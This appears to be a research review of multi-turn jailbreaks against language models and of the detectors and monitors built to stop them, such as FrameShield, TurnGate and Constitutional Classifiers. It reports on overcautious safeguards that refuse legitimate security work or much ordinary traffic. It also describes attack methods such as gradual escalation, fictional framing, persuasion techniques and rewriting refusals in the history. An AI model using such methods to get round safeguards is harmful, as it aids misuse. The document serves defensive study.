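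One of their examples is a five-turn conversation that led a model to write demeaning remarks about poorer people. The attacker began with neutral questions about inequality and stereotypes, and the answers scored 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 out of 5. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The researchers sent the fifth message alone. The answer scored 4, which was too low.
2. They sent the fourth and fifth messages. The final answer scored 5, matching the original.
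3. The effective horizon is therefore 2, and the ratio is 2/5 = 0.4.

The final message did need some context, but only one earlier exchange.

The researchers repeated this for two attack methods with a limit of five turns. They ran X-Teaming against Llama-3.3-70B, and TROJail, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, against Llama-3.1-8B. They started with 200 harmful behaviours, but these produced few five-turn successes for X-Teaming, so they reran that attack with 1,500. This gave 111 five-turn successes with an average ratio of 0.512, or about 2.6 of the five messages. Because these conversations succeeded only on the last turn allowed, they are weak evidence about easier requests.

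For both methods, successful conversations of three or more turns needed an average of roughly 50 to 60% of their messages. This share stayed fairly steady as conversations got longer, so longer attacks relied on more context. Two-turn successes needed about 1.4 or 1.5 messages on average, and five-turn X-Teaming successes needed 2.6.

### Two-turn attacks that needed only one message

The two-turn successes had average ratios of 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. These look like evidence that most of the conversation mattered, but a two-turn conversation can only have a ratio of 0.5 (the last message was enough) or 1 (both were needed). If s is the share that needed only the last message, then:

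average ratio = 0.5s + 1(1 − s) = 1 − 0.5s

This gives s = 2 × (1 − 0.73) = 54% for X-Teaming and s = 2 × (1 − 0.68) = 64% for TROJail. More than half of the "multi-turn" jailbreaks in each set therefore worked again as single messages. The first exchange may have mattered in the rest, which were 46% for X-Teaming and 36% for TROJail.

### How chance affects the measurement

A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a single replay is an unreliable test. In *MultiBreak*, one judge counted 68.2% of the scripted attacks on Llama-3.1-8B as successful on the first try and 93.8% as successful at least once in ten tries. About a quarter of the attacks therefore failed at first and later succeeded with the same messages, although errors by the judge may explain some of the change.

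This variation could make the effective horizon too short. The horizon is the shortest sequence that works, so a five-turn conversation offers four chances for a shorter sequence to succeed by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that the complete sequence always works and that any shorter one works 34% of the time. With one replay at each length, the average horizon would be:

1 + 0.66 + 0.66² + 0.66³ + 0.66⁴ = 2.57 messages

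That is a ratio of 0.51, almost exactly the published result. In this example, the full history nearly triples the chance of success, even though the ratio seems to mean that half of it is unnecessary. The published figure is therefore compatible with early messages having a large effect. The example doesn't show that the figure is wrong, because the real chances probably differ by length.

Chance can also make the horizon look longer, because a short sequence that usually succeeds may fail on its only replay. If even the complete sequence fails when replayed, the conversation has no horizon and can't count towards the average.

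The two-turn results are less vulnerable because there is only one shorter sequence to try. But leaving out conversations in which both replays failed would still raise the share that seemed to need only the last message. Wei, Lee and Erichson acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. It would be most useful to replay the complete conversation as often as the shortened ones and compare their success rates.

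He and colleagues used a different test, in which chance tends to make early turns look more important. They removed one earlier exchange from a conversation, kept the other exchanges and the final message, and had the model write a new final answer. In successful conversations, removing an exchange turned success into failure 47.1% of the time. They called those turns critical and the other 52.9% redundant.

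However, the study selected conversations in which the attack had succeeded, and some of these would fail if the model answered the last message again with nothing removed. If that happened 30% of the time, about 30% of the turns would look critical even if none had any effect. The 47.1% figure therefore probably overestimates the share of turns the attacks needed.

Some of the redundant turns may still matter, since two exchanges can have the same effect. Russinovich and colleagues found something similar within a single answer. They took the model's last answer before the final request and removed the sentence that had most increased the chance of compliance. The remaining sentences still raised that chance to 100%.

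### What early messages can do

An early message can help the attacker find a better wording later. X-Teaming adapts its messages to the model's replies, so the first three messages in the example about inequality may have led to the last two. A replay can't detect this help because it starts from the finished wording. The shifts towards concrete tasks in the GLM-4.7 study are ambiguous for the same reason.

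Deleting the earlier exchanges may not remove all of their content, because an attacker can put what it has learned from them into its final message. *M2S* (2025) does this deliberately by turning human multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages, and reports that these can also be effective. The information in a conversation can therefore matter even when spreading it over several turns does not.

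Early exchanges can also change what the model accepts. Testing this requires keeping the final request fixed, as Meincke and colleagues did when they studied commitment. GPT-4o mini almost never answered the lidocaine request when asked directly, but always answered it after a milder question. Because the final request was the same, a search for better wording can't explain the difference. But in Jordan's experiment, a harmless factual question on the same topic made all nine models less likely to grant the request that followed.

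*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many multi-turn jailbreaks work by changing the model's state. The researchers found that hidden states moved steadily away from refusal-related activity as their conversations progressed. However, their method gives the model a role in every message and replaces its refusals in the conversation history with harmless text, so the drift could come from either of these as well as from gradual build-up. They replaced the refusals because they had noticed that refusing once can make a model more defensive later, which fits Jordan's finding that a prior refusal often lowered compliance.

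He and colleagues also found that successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B usually began with harmless messages and became more harmful, while failed ones often became harmful too early or stayed harmless too long. This pattern fits gradual build-up, but some of it is unavoidable, since an attack can hardly succeed without asking for the harmful material at some point. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, but those on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

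A message can also matter because a later one refers to it. If the final message asks for a paragraph about "it", deleting the earlier messages removes what "it" refers to. The replay then fails because the request is unclear, whether or not the model would comply with a clear one.

Some early messages don't affect whether the model complies with the harmful request. To show this for a particular message, researchers would have to replay the conversation many times with and without it and find similar success rates. They could also replace it with an unrelated message of the same length, which would separate the effect of its content from the effect of a longer conversation. Even if the message made no difference in these tests, it might have helped the attacker write the next one.

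### Conversations that succeed on the first turn

Some multi-turn attacks need no build-up. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques over five turns, and tested it on four open-weight models with 543 harmful requests each. Depending on the model, 63.2–70.5% of the requests succeeded on the first turn. Given the final success rates, this means that 67–84% of all successes came from the opening message. Successful attacks took an average of 1.20 to 1.37 turns, depending on the model.

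The training encouraged early success by dividing the reward for a success by the turn number, so a success on the first turn earned five times as much as an equally harmful answer on the fifth. When the researchers removed this rule for one target model, successes came later and the average success rate fell from 93.0% to 90.4%. The result shows that a multi-turn method can rely mostly on single messages, but other attackers may need longer conversations.

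The multi-turn method's average success rate over five turns was 87.3%, compared with 63.6% for the best single-turn method in the study. After one message, its rate was about 66%, so nearly all of its lead came from the later turns, which gave it both more context and more tries.

Early success makes statistics about whole conversations misleading. The attacker kept sending messages after it had succeeded, so most of the later turns couldn't have contributed to the jailbreak. If an attacker succeeds on the first turn with a logical argument and then tells stories for four turns, a count over the whole conversation would make storytelling look like the main technique.

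For this reason, the researchers compared techniques using only the turns up to the first success. They measured how often each technique succeeded when the attacker used it in a conversation with no earlier success. This removes the irrelevant turns, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a technique, because the attacker chose when to use each one and, as in the GLM-4.7 study, only the harder requests reached the later turns.

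## Detecting a harmful goal behind an ordinary framing

A detector that reads a single message has to recognise a harmful goal in text that may look like ordinary work. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tried to do this by separating the goal from the framing in a model's hidden states. One version of their detector beat an earlier method on all eight models they tested. However, they didn't test it on new kinds of framing, and the published scores imply many false alarms on some models. False alarms are a serious problem for any such detector because nearly all requests are harmless.

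### A prompt as a goal plus a framing

Farzam and colleagues borrow their theory from research on how wording affects people's choices, such as describing a treatment by its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate. They suppose that a model weighs several considerations before it answers:

score = w(F) · (r − b)

Here r is the reward for doing the task and b is the penalty. Each has one number per consideration and depends only on the goal. The framing F sets the weights w, and the model complies if the score exceeds a threshold.

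Suppose a harmful goal scores +3 for usefulness and −5 for safety, and the model refuses when the weighted total is below 0. With both weights at 1, the total is −2 and the model refuses. A framing that lowers the safety weight to 0.4 raises the total to 3 − 2 = +1, and the model complies. Nobody has measured such weights, but the idea fits the roleplay results, in which a strong contrast between harmful and harmless requests remained even when the model stopped refusing.

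The researchers built their dataset, GoalFrameBench, from published jailbreak prompts and harmless requests. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each prompt in two ways, changing only the framing or only the goal. Adding the plain requests brought the total to 6,269 prompts. From these they formed 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 pairs with the same framing.

Many of the harmless prompts also have elaborate framings. One asks how a character in a film script protects creative work from piracy. This makes the test harder, since a fictional scenario alone doesn't show that a request is harmful. But the rewriting sometimes made the labels less clear. A harmless question about how cults indoctrinated people became a request for a chapter with step-by-step recruitment strategies, but was still labelled benign.

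### Training the two parts to separate

The researchers attached a small network to each language model, which they left unchanged. The network turns a hidden state into two lists of numbers, a goal vector and a framing vector. Its training has three main aims:

1. Prompts with the same goal should have similar goal vectors, and prompts with the same framing should have similar framing vectors.
2. The goal vector and framing vector of one prompt should overlap little.
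3. The two vectors together should contain enough information to reconstruct the original hidden state.

For the first aim, the loss for a matching pair is:

loss = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))]

The similarity within the matching pair is s⁺, and each s⁻ is the similarity to a non-matching prompt. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. If the matching prompts have a similarity of 0.9 and the only non-matching prompt has 0.7, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both similarities are 0.9, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69, so training lowers the similarity to the non-matching prompt.

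The goal and framing were only partly separated. In Llama-3-8B, the goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal vectors and the framing explained 18%. In the framing vectors, the framing explained 22% and the goal explained 18%.

Farzam and colleagues deliberately allowed some of this leakage because they thought it might help detection. It probably does, but that weakens the claim that their detector works by recognising framings. If a harmful and a harmless prompt have the same framing, a vector that contains only framing information can't tell them apart. Any success on such prompts must come from leftover information about the goal, or from differences that GPT-4.1 introduced while rewriting. Removing the leftover goal information and testing the detector again would show how much the detector relies on it.

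### The detector and its results

The detector, FrameShield, learns what framing vectors normally look like from about 1,200 benign prompts. It rescales the vectors, ignores the directions in which benign prompts vary most, and sums the squares of the remaining components. A high total means the framing is unusual. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of benign prompts would exceed it if their vectors followed a bell-shaped distribution.

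One version of FrameShield uses the model's last layer, and the other uses the layer that best separated 125 harmful prompts from 125 benign ones. The table compares their accuracy with that of JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads hidden states. The last two columns show FrameShield's accuracy on categories of goal, such as fraud, that the researchers left out of the benign reference set.

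| Model | JBShield | Last layer | Selected layer | Last layer, new goals | Selected layer, new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 82% | 76% | 72% | 83% |
| Llama-2-7B | 73% | 58% | 80% | 69% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 67% | 81% | 72% | 73% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63% | 76% | 81% | 79% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 79% | 76% | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 79% | 94% | 72% | 65% |
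| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 76% | 89% | 73% | 75% |

The selected layer beat JBShield on every model, though by only one point on Llama-3. The layer's best result, 94% on Qwen2.5-7B, fell to 65% on new goal categories.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a detector's errors split between missed jailbreaks and false alarms, but the F1 score, which the researchers also report, helps to estimate the split. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. For the last layer of Llama-2, the accuracy is 58% and the F1 score is 0.70. If half of the test prompts were harmful, the detector caught about 98% of them and wrongly flagged about 82% of the benign ones. By the same calculation, the Llama-3 detector caught about 68% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the benign ones. The intended false-alarm rate of 5% therefore seems to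 hold on some models but not on others.

Leaving categories of goal out of training doesn't test whether the detector works on new framings. The researchers would have to leave out a whole type of framing, such as fiction, and then test the detector on it. Probes trained on known jailbreaks often fail on new methods, so this detector may fail on new framings too. The researchers also trained a separate network for each of the eight models, so the results show that the procedure can be repeated, not that a detector trained on one model works on another.

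Training on more kinds of jailbreak may not solve the problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) added examples resembling one type of attack to the reference data of another hidden-state detector. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of 11 other types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection even of the added type, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

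### Filters that read the message

A filter can instead read the text of a request before the model answers. Farzam and colleagues compared FrameShield with Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, on the original jailbreak prompts. With Llama-3, FrameShield was 96% accurate and Llama Guard 60%. But their F1 scores suggest that the two were tested on different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. Llama Guard's F1 of 0.75 fits 60% accuracy if every prompt was harmful, while FrameShield's 0.86 fits 96% accuracy only if no more than about a fifth were. On FrameShield's mix, a detector that never flagged anything would be at least about 80% accurate.

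Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested text filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, using 417 harmful requests, each paired with a benign one on the same topic. Llama Guard caught 96% of the plain harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6% of the benign ones. When eight jailbreak methods rewrote the harmful requests to attack GPT-4o, Llama Guard caught 38–95% of them, depending on the method. OpenAI's o3, used as a filter, caught 94–100% of the rewritten requests but wrongly flagged 14% of the plain benign ones.

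Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tested. They cite Prompt Guard and o3, but Prompt Guard also flagged every benign request, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can tell jailbreaks from benign requests.

The false alarms were often harmless requests containing threatening words, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed. Some of the "benign" labels are also debatable. One was given to a request for instructions for accessing a cash machine remotely, which a cautious filter could reasonably flag.

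Language models used as filters miss far more harmful requests when the framing looks ordinary. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, had 11 models rate how likely a request was to be harmless, from 0 to 4, and blocked requests that scored below 2. They tested eight existing ways of disguising 100 harmful requests. On average, four methods that produced conspicuously strange text each got less than 4% of requests past the filters, a cipher got about 16% past, and the three methods that resembled ordinary historical questions, training materials or fiction got 50–75% past.

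The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5 and o3 let through only 1% of the requests framed as novel writing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 let through all of them. However, GPT-5 let through 73% of the historical questions.

The methods also differed in ways other than how ordinary they looked. A question about the past, for example, can be a different and less harmful request, so a filter may be right to pass it. For this reason, Xu and colleagues describe the pattern as an association. They didn't measure how many harmless requests the filters blocked, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stricter filter would be practical.

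### Requests that people want answered

Even when a filter detects that an answer could be misused, people may not want it to refuse. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people about seven ambiguous requests, after explaining that answering could help malicious users and refusing could turn away legitimate ones.

| Request | Answer | Unsure | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers obtain personal information | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
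| Common scam techniques, to check whether parents were deceived | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Common gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| How a burglar in the news carried out the crime | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| How hackers in the news broke into a website | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| How someone in the news made a bomb at school | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

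For the first four requests, at least twice as many people wanted an answer as wanted a refusal. Stating a protective purpose didn't guarantee support, since the request to block pornographic sites had the least. The topics and purposes vary together, so the survey can't separate their effects. Respondents also judged only whether the model should respond, not what the response should contain, and someone who wants help recognising a scam may not want a script for running one.

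In a separate question, 66.3% said a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. This doesn't measure how often false refusals happen, because someone who had seen just one in hundreds of requests would also answer yes.

### Whether a list of techniques helps a detector

Another approach is to tell a detector which jailbreak techniques to look for. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) developed a taxonomy of these techniques from earlier research and an exercise in which 48 participants from a master's course attacked Minerva-7B, an Italian language model. The researchers labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations by hand, often giving a conversation several labels.

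| Family of techniques | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (misleading or gradually escalating context) | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload (complexity or distraction) | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict (instructions that compete with refusal) | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation (claims of special access) | 100 | 11.0% |
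| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

The differences are weak evidence about which technique works best, because participants chose and combined their own techniques and some tasks were much easier than others. Attempts to get the model to break an arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time. More than half of the 185 successes came from tasks such as breaking these rules or revealing a hidden word, rather than from tasks that involved producing harmful or biased content.

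Giarrusso and colleagues then tested GPT-5 as a detector on the other 91 successes. They gave it only the user's messages and had it classify whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 60 (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it; adding the taxonomy gained 13 detections and lost two. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.007).

But the test included no benign conversations. The taxonomy lists role play, academic purposes, urgency and even capital letters, all of which appear in ordinary messages. If the taxonomy only made GPT-5 flag more conversations of every kind, detection would rise in the same way. A second test suggests that GPT-5 still didn't identify techniques well with the taxonomy, since the average share of correct families it named rose only from 22% to 26%.

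Giarrusso and colleagues argue that missing an attack is worse than blocking a harmless prompt. That may be true of a single prompt, but a detector sees far more harmless prompts than attacks.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

1. There are 100 harmful requests, and the detector flags 95 of them.
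2. There are 99,900 harmless requests, and the detector flags 999 of them.
3. The share of flags that are correct is 95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%.

So fewer than one flag in ten is correct. The next table changes the detector but keeps the same 100,000 requests.

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
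| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Catching every harmful request would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about half. That share also depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 100 were harmful, about half of the original detector's flags would be correct.

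The assumed detector is better than many real ones. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors, all based on a model's internal activity, on four models and 12 types of jailbreak. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless messages, the best average detection rate was 41.6%. At that rate, only 4% of flags in the example above would be correct.

A detector's threshold can also fail when harmless messages differ from those used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, and it flagged 11.6–27.2% of harmless messages from real users, depending on the model.

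Harmless requests that look like jailbreaks are even harder to classify. A detector described in *CT0* (2026) caught 96.6% of harmful requests in a public test set but flagged 30 of 210 (14.3%) harmless requests written in a similar style. That rate would overstate false alarms in ordinary traffic, where such requests are presumably less common, while a rate measured on simple questions would understate them.

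A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a second check instead of a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe that needs little compute passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a second classifier instead of blocking it. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the complete system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate would be far below 1%. But the system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it also monitors the answer. The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, which helps explain why combining them worked better than combining two text classifiers.

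### What concreteness and task framing can add

Clear tasks, rules and output formats make some jailbreaks more successful, but they are also normal features of work requests. How much such a feature helps a detector depends on how much more common it is in harmful requests:

new odds of harm = old odds × (share of harmful requests with the feature / share of harmless requests with it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 requests is harmful, and that 90% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones present a clear task. Seeing a clear task then raises the chance of harm only to about one in 667, and a detector that flagged every clear task would flag most harmless requests. General measures of a message's form, such as its complexity, may do no better. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that in real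 chat logs, the complexity of jailbreak attempts overlapped substantially with that of normal conversations.

Concreteness could be more useful once a detector suspects a harmful goal. Many of the false alarms that Xin and colleagues describe were requests for history or explanation, which a second check could separate from requests for something usable. Suppose the detector in the original example applies such a check to its 1,094 flags, and the check keeps 90% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones. About 86 correct flags and 200 false alarms would remain, raising the share of correct flags from 8.7% to 30%. These figures are also invented, and none of these studies tested this combination. The check would miss harmful requests disguised as questions about history.

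Looking for a harmful goal would help least where legitimate work is also concrete. When Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, security professionals complained that its safeguards blocked code reviews and treated requests to write secure code as cybersecurity work, according to cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese news report. An attacker and a defender can use the same words to ask a model to find the flaws in a program. Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes that give approved security professionals fewer restrictions, so the companies can use information about the requester that isn't in the message.

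## Detection across a conversation and in the answer

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a harmful goal that is clear only from earlier messages or from the model's reply. Monitors that follow a whole conversation and classifiers that check the answer as the model writes it have both stopped attacks that simpler filters miss. Their false-alarm rates are hard to compare because some researchers measured them on ordinary traffic and others on harmless conversations chosen to resemble attacks.

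### Three simple defences on GLM-4.7

Chen and colleagues tested three defences against their multi-turn attack, using the 80 HarmBench behaviours from their ablations. The first, a perplexity filter, blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable, such as strings of random characters. The second paraphrases each message before GLM-4.7 receives it. The third, a guardrail, is another language model that blocks messages it classifies as unsafe.

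| Defence | Messages blocked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 70.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 0 | 76.8% |
| Guardrail | 6 | 67.5% |

The perplexity filter had little chance of working because it blocked text with a perplexity above 175, and the attack's fluent messages all scored between 17 and 80. Paraphrasing mainly helps against attacks that depend on exact characters, since rewording leaves a clear task or a believable situation intact.

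The apparent rise under paraphrasing may not be real. No whole number of successes out of 80 gives 76.8%, and the largest smaller sample that does is 69 behaviours, with 53 successes. At least 11 behaviours therefore seem to be missing from that run. If the attack failed on all the missing behaviours, its success rate would be 66.3%, which is lower than with no defence.

With the guardrail, the number of successful attacks fell from 56 to 54, and most attacks still succeeded. The approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 12, so the guardrail might have helped somewhat or not at all.

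All three defences act on the incoming message, and none checks the answer. The test covered only one model and one attack, and used no harmless messages, so it gives no false-alarm rates. It shows that these defences are not enough against this attack, but provides no evidence about monitors that read more than the incoming message.

### Tracking concreteness after a refusal

Chen and colleagues propose that defences should track how concrete a user's requests become after a refusal, and whether harmless-looking requests together serve a prohibited goal. They base this on their finding that scores rose when the attack switched to a concrete task after a poor reply. They did not build or test such a monitor.

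Many successful attacks would never trigger this signal, because tracking starts only after a refusal. On three of the six models attacked, the average conversation needed fewer than two messages, so there was often no refusal. The signal would be more useful on models that already resist the attack.

False alarms are a bigger concern, because ordinary users also clarify requests that a model has refused. Someone who asks about a medicine and gets a refusal might add the patient's age, the dose and the reason for asking. A monitor would have to distinguish this added context from a shift towards asking for something a person could carry out. Even then, it would flag harmless users who replace a vague question with a request for exactly what they need.

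Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of conversations containing a refusal have a harmful goal, and that requests become more concrete in 80% of the harmful conversations and 40% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such conversations, the monitor would flag 40 harmful and 380 harmless, so 9.5% of its flags would be correct. That is nearly twice the 5% base rate, which might justify a closer check but not an automatic block. The result depends heavily on how often ordinary users become more concrete, and an experiment containing only attacks can't measure that.

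*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a related monitor that reads all of a user's requests so far and estimates whether they are malicious when taken together. With GPT-5.2, it interrupted 35.2% of the test's harmless conversations about sensitive technical subjects. This monitor did not measure concreteness or wait for a refusal, so the figure is only a rough guide to a monitor of the kind that Chen and colleagues propose, which could do better or worse.

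### How TurnGate decides when to block

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector has to consider the dialogue history. Shen and colleagues built a monitor called TurnGate that receives, at each turn, the conversation so far, the new request and the answer that the model has written but not yet delivered. It then either delivers the answer or blocks it.

TurnGate is designed to block at the first turn where the answer would complete the information a capable person needs to achieve the harmful goal. Shen and colleagues call this the closure turn. Blocking earlier may interrupt someone with a legitimate interest, while blocking later lets the harmful information through. The closure turn depends on the answers as well as the requests, so the same series of questions may never reach one if the model gives only general advice.

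To create training data, the researchers ran an automated attacker against a commercial model and recorded the turn at which a judge model classified the information as sufficient. They also generated harmless conversations with similar vocabulary. The resulting dataset has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity.

TurnGate is based on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. It first learned from turns labelled "pass" or "block", and then from a system of rewards and penalties:

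| Decision | Harmful conversation, before closure | Harmful conversation, at closure | Harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Reward | Penalty | Reward |
| Block | Penalty | Reward | Penalty |

One version of the scoring penalizes early blocks less the closer they come to the closure turn. An early block earns partial credit equal to its turn number divided by the closure turn, so blocking at turn 2 when closure comes at turn 4 earns half the credit of an exact block.

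### TurnGate's results

The next table compares TurnGate with four other monitors on held-out conversations. The last three columns show what happened in harmful conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Blocked at closure | Blocked early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| Same model before reward training | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
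| GPT-5.2, requests only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, conversation and answer | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama Guard, conversation and answer | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful conversations in time, about half of them at exactly the right turn. Based on the published averages, its early blocks came about two turns too soon. Early blocks still prevent the harm, but they suggest that TurnGate often reacts to a conversation's subject or direction before the information is complete.

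It also interrupted 16.6% of the harmless conversations. These were deliberately difficult, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, but the researchers did not measure that. The test conversations came from only about 60 harmful and 60 harmless starting requests, with up to 20 conversations per request, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent conversations would.

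Access to more text wasn't enough for reliable detection. Llama Guard received the conversation and the answer, as TurnGate did, but missed almost all the harmful conversations. GPT-5.2 missed more of them when it could read the answers than when it read only the requests, although it also interrupted fewer harmless conversations. Different instructions may explain much of this. The version that could read the answers had to decide whether the latest answer was harmful, while the other had to decide whether all the requests together had a malicious purpose.

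Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to see the answer to decide accurately. Their reasoning is sound, because only the answer shows what the user is about to learn. But their main comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing the answer, since TurnGate also had special training that the request-only monitors lacked. A fairer test would train the same model on the same conversations with the answers removed.

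TurnGate did worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained it only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 20.8% when they trained it on cybersecurity. When they trained it only on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2% of harmful chemistry conversations, compared with 11.8% when they trained it on chemistry, and it interrupted 26.1% of harmless ones, compared with 2.6%. TurnGate missed more than twice as many attacks in both cases, although Shen and colleagues call the loss of performance moderate.

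In these tests, a block ended the conversation. When an automated attacker could continue after a block, its success rate rose from 26% after one round of attempts to nearly 68% after five. TurnGate still did better than the other defences in that comparison, but a monitor that stops most single conversations can give much weaker protection against a persistent attacker.

The closure turn is an estimate. A second model checked the labels, but the true closure turn can differ between users because someone who already knows part of a process needs fewer answers to complete it.

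### Training on short-range rewards

Wei, Lee and Erichson tested whether TurnGate's training needs to consider rewards from much later in a conversation. In the original method, the training signal for a decision at turn i is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the last turn, T:

signal = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

They limited this sum to a fixed number of later turns. In the shortest version, each decision received only its own reward, rᵢ.

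They compared the versions using a score that combines the share of harmless conversations passed, B, with the credit earned on harmful ones, H:

combined score = 2BH / (B + H)

The original TurnGate results give a score of 0.699 (B = 0.834, H = 0.602). The version Wei, Lee and Erichson trained scored 0.644 and missed 30.6% of harmful conversations, compared with 17.7% for the original. They trained it for three passes through the data instead of five, which may explain part of the gap.

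With the original blocking threshold, longer reward windows generally gave better results. But the versions produced scores on different scales, so the same threshold made some block more readily than others. When the researchers used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each version, the difference almost disappeared. The combined score was 0.661 with only the current reward and 0.664 with all the later ones.

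The result was consistent on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the probability that the monitor assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen closure turn than to a randomly chosen harmless or earlier turn. This probability was 0.810 with only the current reward and 0.809 with all the rewards.

This doesn't mean the monitor can ignore earlier messages. Every version read the whole conversation before each decision, and only the training rewards differed. Even the reward for a single turn depended on earlier turns, because the judge had used the accumulated information to identify the closure turn. All the versions also started from a model already trained on these labels.

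To find out how much text the monitor needs to recognise an attack, researchers would have to remove earlier messages from its input and measure the change in missed attacks and false alarms. The effective horizon doesn't show how much text the monitor needs either, because it measures how much of a conversation the attack itself needs.

### Other responses to a suspicious conversation

A monitor can respond to a suspicious conversation without blocking it. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success from a moderator model that warns the main model about possible malicious intent. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that weighs two explanations of the user's behaviour, chooses an action and adapts the reply to the user's likely intent. Such responses could make a false alarm less harmful, since a legitimate user might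 still get a useful answer.

The timing of the check also matters. In *THRD* (2026), one component judges each answer after the user has received it, and the result affects the decision at the next turn. *THRD* argues that one partly helpful answer rarely completes a harmful task. When one does, this component acts too late. TurnGate instead holds back every answer until it has made a decision.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

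Anthropic has tested answer monitoring on a much larger scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution" of written rules that describe permitted and prohibited content. Language models used the rules to generate training examples for two classifiers. One reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and updates its estimate of harm after every token, so it can stop the answer partway through.

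The researchers first built a prototype to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all of ten prohibited questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing, nobody had submitted one that answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype was too strict for normal use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service.

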